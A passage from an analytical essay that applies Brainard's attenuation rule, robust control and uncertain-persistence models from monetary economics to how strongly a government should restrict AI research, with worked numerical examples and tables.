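A brake that tends to fail when progress surges has a negative c and should be used less. At c = −0.1 the response falls to 0.72, and a sufficiently negative c could bring it to zero, which never happens when the errors are independent. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found that an uncertain policy coefficient weakens the response, and noted that economists following Brainard had attributed cases where the response is stronger to this kind of covariation.

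For AI, the sign of c depends on the type of restriction and the source of the surprises. Suppose the government limits the use of AI systems in AI research. If progress beats the forecast because those systems have become better researchers than expected, the limit reduces progress by more than planned, and c is positive. Suppose instead the government caps the computing power available for experiments. If progress beats the forecast because somebody has found a method that needs little computing power, the cap is least effective when the government most needs it, and c is negative. A chip shortage would also make c negative, because it slows progress while making the cap more effective. Even if the two restrictions had the same average effect and the same variance, the government should use the first more forcefully.

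### Several instruments

A policymaker with one target needs only one instrument if she knows its effect. Brainard found that when the effects are uncertain, she should generally use every instrument she has.

Suppose the government has two restrictions, each with k = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and their errors are independent. If it uses an amount r of each, the expected loss, again without the variance of u, is

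(x − 2kr)² + 2σ²r²

which is lowest when

r = kx / (2k² + σ²)

With x = 1 this is 1/2.25, or 0.44 of each. The total response is 0.89, compared with 0.8 for a single instrument, and the expected loss falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Using two instruments reduces risk in the same way as spreading money over many shares. One restriction may turn out weaker than expected while the other turns out stronger, so their errors partly cancel and the government can respond more strongly in total. With ten such instruments it would use about 0.1 of each, for a total of 0.98 and a loss of only 0.02, so attenuation would almost disappear.

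When the errors of policy instruments are independent, the government should use each instrument in proportion to its average effect divided by the variance of that effect. If the second instrument has a variance of 1 instead of 0.25, the best mix is 0.67 of the first and 0.17 of the second. Adding the second instrument still lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.17. Williams (2013), at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also thought that moderation could be the best policy under uncertainty, but advised using the instrument with the least uncertain effect first. In Brainard's simple case, the government should use that instrument alone only if its effect is certain, and otherwise use it for most of the response.

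The gain from spreading the response across two instruments depends heavily on how independent their errors are. If the errors always move together, the second instrument adds nothing, and the best total is still 0.8 with a loss of 0.20. With a correlation of 0.5, the best total is 0.84 and the loss is 0.16, a bit under half of the gain with independent errors.

Errors in the estimated effects of different AI restrictions could easily be correlated. A compulsory delay and a cap on computing power would both become less effective if research moved to another country, and both would fail if inspectors could not see what companies were doing in their data centres. Five rules that depend on the same inspectors are closer to one instrument than to five. A government that wants Brainard's gain from diversification should look for measures that would fail for different reasons, and two of those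 might work better than a long list of measures that share a weakness.

### How the result became a maxim

According to *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, a Bank of England paper, Holt showed in 1962, before Brainard's work, that policy works less well when the policymaker is unsure of the model's parameters. Brainard worked out how the policymaker should respond to that uncertainty.

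Blinder did the most to bring the result into central banking. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive *Statements and Speeches of Alan S. Blinder* includes his Cambridge lectures, which share the title *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* with his 1998 book. In a passage that Jefferson quotes, Blinder wrote that Brainard's result had been "never far from my mind" at the Fed, and that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". Walsh (2004) observed in *Implications of a Changing Economic Structure for the Strategy of Monetary Policy* that the result seemed to capture how policymakers already viewed their decisions. It probably spread more easily because it gave them a mathematical reason for an existing habit.

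Later central bankers expressed the idea without mathematics, and an article from the Banque de France gives two examples. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Fed, compared policy to a medicine of unknown potency and recommended "a somewhat smaller dose". Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Powell's comparison matches Brainard's model because potency corresponds to the policy effect k. Draghi's fits less closely because somebody in a dark room does not know where the furniture is. That is uncertainty about the state of the world, which does not affect the size of the response in Brainard's model.

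Jefferson also applies Brainard's logic loosely in his own history, where he sees it in Greenspan's suggestion to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. Greenspan was unsure about x rather than k, because he thought x might be smaller than the forecasts implied. A policymaker who forecast rising inflation and was unsure only of k would have raised rates at that meeting, but by somewhat less than the full amount.

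In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), Barlevy writes that Brainard was careful to say which kinds of uncertainty justify a smaller response, but that people sometimes cite his result "misleadingly" as a rule for coping with any uncertainty. As counterexamples, he cites Chow (1973), Craine (1979) and Söderström (2002), in which uncertainty can make the best response stronger than it would be under certainty.

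Central bankers do not always follow the maxim, either. Powell used a medicine metaphor to recommend the smaller dose, but he also said in 2018 that in a crisis a promise to do "whatever it takes" would probably work better than a promise of cautious steps. The Banque de France article presents Brainard's argument mainly to criticise it, since the bank's own economists think the case for caution weakens when the public comes to expect it.

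The maxim has also spread to policies with much less evidence behind them than interest rates have. *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, another Bank of England paper, deals with rules for keeping the whole financial system stable. Nobody had used these tools before, so their effects were unclear, and nobody can directly observe the stability they aim at. The paper reports a prevalent view that a policymaker unsure of what a tool does "should use it gingerly", and traces this view to Brainard. Restrictions on AI research are also untried and have a target that nobody can directly observe, so officials may well hear the same advice about them.

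### What makes the effect of an AI restriction uncertain

Whether that advice is right for AI depends on why the government is unsure of k. Applying Brainard's rule to AI is an inference from a simple model, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

Companies can make up for less of one input by using more of another. Cotra's square-root formula for the rate of discovery gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a rule halves the computing power available for experiments and nothing else changes, discovery slows by 29 percent. The slowdown is 19 percent if labour has a weight of 0.7 in the formula instead of 0.5, and 38 percent if its weight is 0.3. If a government considers these three weights equally likely, the standard deviation of the effect is about 28 percent of its average. Brainard's rule then calls for about 93 percent of the full response, so not knowing the weights is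 a poor reason for restraint.

But companies would not leave everything else unchanged. With equal weights, doubling research labour would undo the effect of halving computing power. Hiring that many people takes a long time, but running more copies of an AI researcher might not. Those copies also need chips, so a rule that covered all of a company's computing power, rather than just experiments, would limit how many it could run. A rule's effect therefore depends partly on how it is drafted, and a government can reduce the part of σ² that comes from drafting before it restricts anything.

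When research can move abroad or out of sight, the effect of restricting it is closer to all or nothing. Suppose each unit of restriction lowers the gap by 0.4 if companies comply and by nothing if the research moves to another country, and the government thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The average effect is 0.2 per unit, so a government that treated this average as certain would impose 5 units to close a gap of 1. The gap would then fall to −1 if companies complied and stay at 1 if the research moved. Either way, it would be as far from zero as if the government had done nothing.

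Brainard's rule gives 2.5 units, which is exactly what the government would impose if it were certain of compliance. This is no accident. The denominator k² + σ² is the average of the squared effect. If the effect is K with probability p and zero otherwise, the rule becomes

r = pKx / pK² = x/K

and p drops out. When the restriction does nothing, its size makes no difference to the gap, so the government should choose the size that is right if the restriction works.

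A common argument against restricting AI is that the restriction might not work. In this model, that possibility is a reason not to compensate with a stricter rule, but it doesn't justify a weaker one than would be best if it were certain to work. If the rule might fail only partly, the best response is stronger. With an effect of either 0.4 or 0.1, it is 2.9 units, compared with 2.5 if the effect were certain to be 0.4. It is still attenuated relative to the benchmark of 4 units that the average effect of 0.25 implies.

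The model includes only the gap, but a rule that drives researchers abroad does other harm even if it slows nothing, including lost industry and less oversight of the work. These harms grow with r, so they are a reason to do less when failure is likely. This reason is different from Brainard's, and anyone who relies on it should say how large the harms are.

Hidden work could also make the restriction lower the measured gap more than the real one. Official data would then show a large and reliable k, so the government would be overconfident and restrict too little.

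A restriction might backfire and widen the gap if companies rush their riskiest research before it takes effect, or if less careful developers elsewhere take over. Suppose each unit of restriction has an 80 percent chance of lowering the gap by 0.4 and a 20 percent chance of raising it by 0.1. The average reduction is 0.3 per unit, and the best response is 2.3 units, a little below the 2.5 that would be best if each unit were certain to lower the gap by 0.4. The government should abandon the restriction only if it expects the harm to outweigh the benefit on average.

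**Algorithmic progress that needs little computing power.** Reasoning training, the rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, was a change in method. If the next such method takes little computing power to discover and apply, a cap on computing power will hardly affect it. This possibility lowers the average k of a cap and also makes c negative, because the cap is weakest when progress jumps. It may be the strongest argument in Brainard's model for a restrained cap, and it is also a reason to pair the cap with a measure that does not depend on computing power.

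**Restrictions with stronger effects than intended.** In Brainard's model, the case for holding back rests on the chance of overshooting, although most of the debate about k concerns weak effects. A compulsory twelve-week delay could set work back by a year if it broke up research teams or frightened off investors. Companies unsure of what a vague rule forbids might stop safe work as well as dangerous work. An official who wants to attenuate a restriction because its effect is uncertain should be able to name outcomes like these and say roughly how likely they are.

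The hardest part is estimating how likely each possible effect is. Without past restrictions to learn from, a government would have to choose σ² by judgement, and the table above shows how much the size of its response depends on that choice. With an average effect of 1, a government that set the standard deviation at 0.25 would respond almost in full, while one that set it at 2 would make a fifth of the full response.

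## How robust control can strengthen or weaken a response

Brainard's rule assumes that the government has correctly estimated how much its policy's effect varies. Robust control allows for errors in that estimate and in other parts of the model. It can call for a stronger or weaker response than Brainard's rule, depending on which part of the model the government distrusts, and sometimes for no response at all.

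### A trusted model and an imagined opponent

Robust control starts from a model that the policymaker thinks is roughly right, and it is mainly a defence against flaws in that model's probabilities that nobody can describe in advance. Hansen and Sargent's textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* calls such flaws "misspecification" and uses "ambiguity" for not knowing how much weight to give competing models.

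The policymaker imagines an opponent who sees her policy and then changes the model's probabilities to do her as much harm as possible. QuantEcon's lecture *Robustness* presents this imaginary opponent as a way to work out how badly a policy could do. The policymaker does not have to believe that nature is hostile, because a policy that limits the damage from errors an enemy would choose also limits the damage from accidental errors of the same size.

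An opponent with no limits would always choose disaster. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, limited the opponent with relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the trusted model gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ and the opponent changes it to qᵢ, then

relative entropy = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where the logarithm is natural and the sum runs over all outcomes. Relative entropy is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Take the government whose advisers split evenly between a gap of 0 and a gap of 2. If the opponent changes the odds from 50–50 to 70–30, the relative entropy is 0.08. It is 0.37 for odds of 90–10, and 0.69 if the opponent makes one camp certain to be right.

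If the trusted model assigns an outcome zero probability, any model that allows that outcome has infinite relative entropy, so the opponent cannot use that model. This method would therefore not protect a government against a restriction backfiring if the government's model assigned that zero probability.

The opponent chooses the probabilities that maximise

average loss − θ × relative entropy

where the average uses the opponent's probabilities. The robustness parameter, θ, is the price of distorting the model. If θ is very high, the opponent leaves the model almost alone and the policymaker minimises the ordinary expected loss. A low θ means that she has little faith in the model.

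The opponent's best choice is to multiply each probability by exp(loss/θ) and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Bad outcomes become more likely, and the worst ones gain the most. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a 2023 journal article with the same title as the chapter, pass on a description of this tilt as a statistical version of Murphy's law. Under the tilted probabilities, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals lossᵢ/θ minus log E[exp(loss/θ)]. When one puts this into the opponent's objective, the average loss cancels and only one term remains. The policymaker should therefore choose the policy that minimises

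θ log E[exp(loss/θ)]

with the average taken under the trusted model. The opponent has dropped out of the calculation. For large θ, the expression is roughly the expected loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2θ, which follows from an expansion in QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*. A robust policymaker thus dislikes losses that vary a lot as well as losses that are high on average.

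With the two camps of advisers, doing nothing leads to a loss of 0 or 4, an average of 2. If θ is 4, the opponent raises the chance that the worried camp is right from 50 to 73 percent, and the expression above comes to 2.48. The middle response, which lowers the gap by 1, leads to a loss of 1 whichever camp is right, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the odds and the value stays at 1 for any θ. This government therefore has no reason to move away from the middle response, even if it distrusts the odds.

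The value of 2.48 also bounds the average loss from doing nothing. Whatever the true odds are, that loss is at most 2.48 plus four times their relative entropy.

### The breakdown point

In the advisers example, the loss from doing nothing cannot exceed 4. As θ falls towards zero, the opponent puts nearly all the weight on the worst outcome, and the method approaches minimax, choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

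When shocks have no upper limit, the method can fail before θ reaches zero. Suppose the shock u follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance v. For large gaps, exp(y²/θ) grows extremely fast, while the probability of such gaps shrinks roughly in line with exp(−y²/2v). The probability shrinks fast enough to keep the average of exp(y²/θ) finite only if θ is greater than 2v. Otherwise the average is infinite, and no restriction can make it finite because the shock arrives whatever the government does.

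This value of θ is the breakdown point. In QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, which applies the method to household saving, it is the point beyond which the problem has no solution. Hansen and Sargent state a corresponding condition, that their formula holds only if the average is finite.

At the breakdown point, the government would distrust its model so much that every policy, including doing nothing, would look infinitely bad, and the method could no longer rank them. An official therefore cannot justify a very strict rule by declaring unlimited distrust of the model. Reaching this point also would not make a catastrophe any more likely. Choosing a sensible θ is a separate problem, discussed with the objections to worst-case planning.

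Above the breakdown point, if the government knows k and the average gap after its restriction is x − kr, the value is

(x − kr)² × θ/(θ − 2v) + a term that does not depend on r

Distrust of the shock multiplies the cost of leaving part of the average gap open.

### When the government distrusts its forecast

Brainard's rule leaves part of the gap open by design, so adding an opponent who can exploit an open gap changes the recommended response. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* provides a simple model of such an opponent, who shifts the average of the shock by w and incurs a penalty of θw². Here, the opponent adds w to the gap.

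This θ uses different units from the one in the exponential formula. If the shock has a variance of 1, moving its average by w has a relative entropy of w²/2, so a θ of 2 here corresponds to 4 there, and the breakdown point is 1 here and 2 there. (In the exponential formula the opponent also makes the shock more variable, but this adds the same amount to the value of every policy.)

Set k = 1, as in the main example of Brainard's rule. The government trusts its estimate of σ², the variance of the policy effect, but not its forecast gap, x. Leaving out the variance of u, the opponent chooses w to maximise

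(x − r + w)² + σ²r² − θw²

For θ above 1, the most damaging choice is

w = (x − r)/(θ − 1)

Substituting this back gives the government's problem, which is to minimise

φ(x − r)² + σ²r², where φ = θ/(θ − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = φx/(φ + σ²)

If x = 1, σ² = 0.25 and θ = 2, then φ = 2 and the response is 2/2.25, or about 0.89. Brainard's rule gives 0.80, and a government that knew the policy effect for certain would choose the full response of 1.

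| θ | φ | Feared addition to the gap, w | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distrust | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

The response rises with distrust of the forecast but never passes 1. The opponent's w is proportional to x − r, the part of the gap that the government leaves open, so the government can weaken the opponent by closing more of it. In this model, distrust therefore undoes part of Brainard's attenuation. A θ of 2, for example, has the same effect on the response as halving σ² in Brainard's rule. If σ² were zero, there would be no attenuation to undo. The government would close the gap completely, w would be zero, and the response would be 1 at any θ above the breakdown point.

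Applying Brainard's rule to a pessimistic forecast gives the same answer. At θ = 2 the opponent adds 0.11 to the gap, and 1.11/1.25 is again 0.89. QuantEcon describes this as a modified form of certainty equivalence for models with many periods, where the policymaker first solves the ordinary problem and then uses deliberately pessimistic forecasts in the solution. An official could do the same by adding a margin to the forecast gap before applying Brainard's rule.

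If the trusted model is right, the robust response raises the expected loss only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21. If the true gap is 1.5, the robust response has an expected loss of 0.57, against 0.65 for Brainard's. But if the true gap is only 0.5, the robust response does worse, at 0.35 against 0.25. The opponent never chooses a smaller gap because Brainard's response leaves the government short of its target on average, so a smaller gap would reduce the government's loss.

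If the government instead forecast a gap of −1, meaning AI was progressing more slowly than society could handle, the opponent would slow progress further. The best response would be −0.89, a stronger push to speed up AI research than Brainard's −0.80. A squared loss penalizes progress that is too slow as much as progress that is equally too fast, so distrusting the forecast strengthens the response in either direction. A government worried only about AI progressing too fast would need a different loss, which a later section covers.

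The variance of the shock now also affects the response, which it did not under certainty equivalence. With θ held at 4 in the exponential formula, the response is 0.84 when the variance is 0.5, 0.89 when it is 1, and 0.94 when it is 1.5. A shift in the average of a noisier shock is harder to detect, so the opponent incurs a smaller penalty for causing one. Noise in the evidence can therefore weaken or strengthen the response. It makes a Bayesian government revise its estimate of the gap less when bad news arrives, as the example with METR's index showed. But a government that also distrusts its forecast will respond more strongly to the estimate it reaches.

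A penalty on using the instrument can also be a reason to leave a gap open, apart from uncertainty about k. In QuantEcon's numerical example, the decision maker steers a variable that keeps 90 percent of its value each period. Because using the instrument carries a penalty, she doesn't cancel the whole 90 percent. If she trusts the model, her best response cancels about 52 percentage points of it. At θ = 2, this rises to about 84. Both figures come from solving the lecture's equations. As θ grows, her response approaches the one she would choose if she trusted the model.

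### When the government distrusts the effect of its policy

In Barlevy's version of Brainard's model, the policymaker instead trusts x but knows only that the error in the policy effect lies between L and H. The policymaker has no probabilities for the values in that range and chooses the response with the smallest worst-case loss.

For any response, the worst case is at one end of the range. If the restriction is light, the government should fear the weakest effect, which leaves most of the gap open. If the restriction is heavy, it should fear the strongest effect, which overshoots. The best response makes the two misses equal in size:

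x − (k + L)r = (k + H)r − x

Solving for r gives

r = x / (k + (L + H)/2)

as long as even the weakest effect, k + L, is positive. The denominator is the midpoint of the possible effects. With k = 1 and x = 1:

| Range of errors | Range of effects | Best response | Its worst-case loss | Worst-case loss from responding with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
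| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.8 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

All three governments have the same best estimate of k and equally wide ranges. The first does less than the full response of 1 because it mainly fears that its policy will be too powerful, while the third does 43 percent more than the full response because it mainly fears that its policy will be too weak.

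The government with the symmetric range makes the full response. If the effects of 0.5 and 1.5 were equally likely, the response under Brainard's rule would be only 0.80. This smaller response lowers the average loss but raises the largest possible loss from 0.25 to 0.36.

Barlevy thinks that a central bank's range for k will often be roughly symmetric. If the bank estimates k from past data and the shocks are symmetric, errors in either direction should be equally hard to detect. The robust response is then the same as if the bank knew k. A government restricting AI research has no such data, and there is no reason to expect its fears of evasion and disruption to balance.

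### When the policy might backfire

If the range includes effects below zero, the formula no longer applies, and Barlevy finds that the best response is to do nothing.

Suppose the forecast gap is 1 and each unit of restriction narrows it by somewhere between −0.1 and 0.4. If the government restricts research by r units, the gap could grow to 1 + 0.1r. Subsidising research could widen it even faster. Only doing nothing guarantees that the gap will not exceed 1. In the earlier example, where the effect was either 0.4 or −0.1, Brainard's rule gave a restriction of 2.3 units. The worst-case rule gives zero, however unlikely the government thinks the negative effect is.

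The recommended response drops abruptly when the weakest possible effect changes from positive to negative. Suppose the strongest possible effect is 0.4 per unit. If the weakest is 0.01, the formula gives a response of 4.9 units. If the weakest is −0.01, the answer is zero, although dropping from 4.9 units to zero lowers the worst-case loss only from 1.10 to 1. If the effect turned out to be 0.2, 4.9 units would have closed almost all of the gap that doing nothing would leave.

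Barlevy objects to this jump, which occurs at a threshold that Brainard's rule does not have. Near the threshold, many responses have almost the same worst-case loss but very different losses in other cases, so a tiny difference in the worst case determines the choice. He says this gives robust control "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect", though he allows that a dire pessimist would be comfortable with it.

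The rule also cannot choose between responses exactly at the threshold. If the effect of a restriction lies between 0 and 0.4, where 0 could mean that the research moves abroad, the worst-case loss is 1 for every response from 0 to 5 units. Admissibility, an older idea from decision theory, narrows the choice. Hansen and Sargent call a policy admissible if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. Here, a restriction of 2.5 units never does worse than a lighter one and does better whenever restrictions have any effect. This rules out every response below 2.5 units, including doing nothing, without assigning any probabilities.

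### How a penalty changes the result

The jump occurs partly because the range has a sharp edge, so an effect of −0.01 counts as possible but a slightly lower one does not. Barlevy notes that using a penalty, as Hansen and Sargent do, removes the need for such an edge, because effects become gradually harder for the opponent to use the further they are from the trusted model.

A penalty still leaves open which effects the trusted model allows. Suppose a government is unsure only of the effect of its policy, with an average effect of 1, a variance of 0.25 and a gap of 1. In one version the effect is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances. In the other it follows a normal distribution. Brainard's rule gives 0.80 for both because it uses only the average and the variance. Minimising θ log E[exp(loss/θ)] gives different answers:

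| θ in the exponential formula | Response if the effect is 0.5 or 1.5 | Response if the effect is normal |
|---|---|---|
| No distrust | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Approaching zero | 1 | 0 |

With two possible effects, the opponent makes the weak one more likely, raising its chance to 68 percent when θ is 0.2, and the government compensates by restricting more. With a normal distribution, the opponent can also use enormous or negative effects. Each unit of restriction magnifies these, so the government protects itself by restricting less. The problem as a whole has no breakdown point in this case, because a small enough restriction always keeps the average finite.

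The response now shrinks smoothly instead of jumping to zero. But even when a government distrusts only its estimate of the policy's effect, the mean and variance of that effect do not determine whether it should respond more or less strongly than under Brainard's rule. The government also has to specify whether the policy might backfire or be far too strong.

### What the place of distrust means for AI

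In all these examples, the direction of the adjustment depends on which assumptions the government distrusts. Barlevy draws a similar lesson from the economic literature. The early papers that made robust control look aggressive dealt with different kinds of uncertainty from Brainard's, such as uncertainty about how long shocks last. In Barlevy's examples of that kind, minimising the expected loss can also lead to a stronger response than would be best under certainty. Brainard's analysis and robust control therefore reach different conclusions partly because they were applied to different problems. Hansen and Sargent object to what they call "misplaced wisdom", the view that admitting uncertainty should make policymakers more passive.

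Nobody derived these results for AI, so what follows is an inference from simple models.

A government might have a fair idea of what its restriction does but doubt its measurements of AI progress. It has good reason for doubt, because METR's ratio for Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on METR's choice of analysis. This government should do more than Brainard's rule implies, but no more than the full response to its best estimate. If the standard deviation of the policy effect is a modest quarter of its mean, Brainard's rule already gives 94 percent of the full response, so doubt about the measurements can add at most 6 percentage points. In this one-period model, the possibility that progress is faster than estimated is then a weak argument for a much stricter rule. The argument is stronger when uncertainty about the policy effect has made the government very cautious.

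**Distrust of a restriction's strength.** Robust control can call for a stricter or lighter restriction, depending on which end of the range of possible effects lies further from the best estimate. Suppose the government's best estimate is that each unit of restriction lowers the gap by 0.25, so that closing a gap of 1 takes 4 units. If it fears that companies will evade the restriction, it might put the effect between 0.05 and 0.3. The midpoint is 0.175, and the worst-case rule calls for 5.7 units, though the model leaves out any other damage from such a strict restriction. If it fears that the restriction will frighten off investors and stop safe work, it might put the effect between 0.2 and 0.6, and the worst-case rule calls for 2.5 units. Opponents of a restriction sometimes raise both fears together, but in this model fear of evasion leads to a stricter restriction and fear of disruption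 to a lighter one.

**Doubt about whether a restriction helps.** A government that uses the strict worst-case rule and thinks a restriction might widen the gap should not use it at all. Under this rule, anyone who gets officials to include that possibility among those they guard against can block the restriction, even if the possibility is remote and the harm would be slight. Officials would be wise to ask for some evidence before including it, and to look for restrictions they are more confident would narrow the gap.

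A government could easily distrust both the forecast and the policy effect. If the opponent can add w to the gap for a penalty of θw² and can also choose the effect from Barlevy's range, φ multiplies the losses at both ends of the range equally, so the best response is the same as before. If the policy might backfire, doing nothing is therefore still the best response under the worst-case rule, even when the government also fears that AI progress is much faster than forecast. The greater danger raises the worst-case loss from acting as well as the loss from doing nothing.

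Hansen and Sargent suggest combining such doubts by using two penalties, one for distrust of the weights on competing models and one for distrust of each model's own probabilities. They find a single penalty too constraining for many problems. A government could treat rival accounts of a restriction's effect as competing models, then base the first penalty on how much it doubts its weights on them and the second on how much it doubts each account's forecast. If it had good evidence that backfiring was rare but little confidence in its measurements of AI progress, it could guard mainly against faster progress without basing the policy on a remote chance of backfiring.

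## When the gap persists or compounds

In the analysis so far, the government faces the gap only once. But today's gap often affects the next one, and the government may not know what share carries over, called the persistence, ρ. In Brainard's model, uncertainty about the policy effect weakens the best response, but economists who have studied uncertainty about persistence mostly find that it strengthens the response.

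### Shocks that last

Sargent was one of the first to make this argument, in *Comment*, a 1999 discussion of a monetary model by the economist Laurence Ball. Ball's model treats each period's shock as unrelated to the last. Sargent looked for the interest-rate rule that would perform best if the shocks were instead related in whatever pattern did the most harm. The best rule under Ball's assumption has response coefficients of 1.04 and 0.82. As Sargent increased the policymaker's distrust of the model, they rose to 1.17 and 1.13, and then to 1.55 and 2.08. The robust policymaker treats each shock as larger and longer-lasting than the model implies, and so reacts more strongly.

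With this protection, Sargent's measure of the damage from the worst pattern of shocks falls from 3.13 to 2.22, but his measure of the average damage if Ball's model is right rises from 1.57 to 1.97.

Barlevy built a simpler version that one can work by hand. The policy effect, k, is known and equal to 1, and the gap that would exist without any policy follows

x(t) = ρ·x(t−1) + noise

The government sees x(t−1) but must act before the new noise arrives. It restricts research by a·x(t−1), where a is a number it chooses once and keeps. If it knew ρ, it would set a equal to ρ. Suppose it knows only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The average squared gap, measured in units of the noise's variance, is then

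(ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²) + 1

The denominator is there because lasting shocks accumulate. The variance of x is 1.3 times the noise variance when ρ is 0.5, and 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9.

A government certain that ρ was at the midpoint would respond with 0.70. If ρ is really 0.5 or 0.9, that response is off by 0.2, but the error adds 0.05 to the loss when ρ is 0.5 and 0.21 when ρ is 0.9. Under the worst-case rule, the government would respond with 0.77, which adds 0.09 in both cases.

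Barlevy points out that a government that minimises its expected loss, with beliefs spread symmetrically around 0.70, would also respond with more than 0.70. Worst-case thinking is therefore not the cause of the stronger response. This government's best choice of a is an average of the possible values of ρ, with extra weight on those that make x vary more. If it thinks every value between 0.5 and 0.9 is equally likely, it should respond with 0.74. If it thinks ρ is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability, it should respond with 0.82, which is more than the worst-case rule recommends.

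Both methods give a stronger response because large gaps mostly occur when ρ is high, where a weak response does more damage. A government that looked at today's x and cared only about the next period would have no such reason to respond more strongly, and would choose 0.70 under either method. The size of the increase also depends on how close ρ might come to 1. If ρ ranges from 0.5 to 0.99, the midpoint is about 0.75 but the worst-case response is 0.92. The formula fails when ρ is 1 or above, because the variance of x then has no limit.

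Barlevy's government cannot learn, since it must keep the same value of a forever. A real government would watch x and narrow its range for ρ. The model also assumes that restricting research today has no effect on tomorrow's x. This assumption fits AI poorly, because slowing research this year leaves weaker systems to work on next year's research.

### Doubt that grows with the gap

When policy does affect the next gap, uncertainty about the gap's persistence, ρ, is another reason to respond strongly. If ρ has a variance of σρ², a gap of x today adds σρ²x² to the variance of tomorrow's gap, so halving today's gap removes three quarters of that added variance. For this reason, Söderström (2002) found in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively than if it were certain. Uncertainty about the other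 parameters in his model weakened the response, as in Brainard's.

Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, notes that uncertainty about persistence makes Söderström's bank respond more strongly only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation. If inflation is its only goal, it responds as it would under certainty, because it already aims to close the whole expected gap.

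But Craine (1979), in *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty*, had found a tighter policy in a model with a single goal. In Pinkwart's account of that model, output depends on its own previous level and on the growth of the money supply. Uncertainty about the effect of previous output leads the policymaker to let the money supply grow more slowly on average.

Pinkwart traces the disagreement to what the uncertain ρ multiplies. In Söderström's model, ρ multiplies the distance between inflation and its target, so uncertainty about ρ has no effect once inflation is on target. If ρ multiplies inflation itself, the uncertainty still has some effect at the target. If the errors are also independent, the bank should keep its interest rate higher than it would under certainty, even when inflation is on target and output is normal.

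The same choice arises with AI. Faster research might multiply the whole pace of progress rather than just the part above what society can handle. Suppose society can handle an acceleration factor of 1.5, and next year's pace is this year's multiplied by an uncertain number with a standard deviation of 0.2. If restriction has no drawbacks and its effect is known, a government that cares equally about all future years should aim for a pace of about 1.44 rather than 1.5, because a lower pace leaves less for the uncertain number to multiply.

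In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) applied robust methods to post-pandemic inflation. They concluded that high uncertainty warranted raising interest rates earlier than in their baseline to guard against prolonged inflation away from target, and that the downside of doing so was modest.

### When the gap feeds on itself

None of this yet deals with a gap that grows. Suppose that policy acts directly on the gap that the next period inherits:

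x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) − k·r(t)

Here ρ and k are averages. The actual persistence and the actual policy effect vary around them from period to period, independently of each other and of the past, with variances σρ² and σ². If the government restricts research by f units for each unit of today's gap, then

E[x(t+1)²] = [(ρ − kf)² + σρ² + σ²f²] × x(t)²

The expression in square brackets is the factor by which the expected squared gap grows each period. It is smallest when

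f = kρ/(k² + σ²)

This is Brainard's rule applied to ρx, the gap the government should expect tomorrow if it does nothing. With this f, the growth factor is

σρ² + ρ²σ²/(k² + σ²)

The expected squared gap stays bounded if the factor is below 1, even if new shocks arrive every period, but grows without limit if the factor is above 1. No other rule can prevent this growth, because no restriction does better in any single period and past periods provide no information about the next one's errors.

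Engineers at MIT found this limit in the 1970s. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, used a similar one-variable example to show that no optimal policy exists over an unlimited future once uncertainty about the parameters passes a threshold. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, proved that a rule that responds in proportion to the gap can keep the gap stable only if a certain quantity is below 1. That quantity is the growth factor above when the errors in ρ and k are uncorrelated.

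With k = 1 and σ² = 0.25, as in the main example of Brainard's rule, and a known ρ, the growth factor under the rule is 0.2ρ². Brainard's rule can therefore contain a gap that would otherwise multiply by up to 2.24 each period, and no rule can contain a gap that grows faster. The full response, which sets f at ρ/k to try to close the whole gap, has a growth factor of 0.25ρ² and can contain growth only up to 2. The next table gives the largest ρ that each response can contain when the average policy effect is 1.

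| Standard deviation of the policy effect | Brainard's rule, ρ known | Full response, ρ known | Brainard's rule, ρ with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Brainard's caution can therefore still be right when the gap compounds. When the policy effect is very uncertain, the full response can make the gap worse. In the last row, a gap that would shrink by 40 percent each period if left alone grows under the full response, because the response adds so much variance. But if the standard deviation of ρ reaches 1, no rule works, even when the government knows k exactly.

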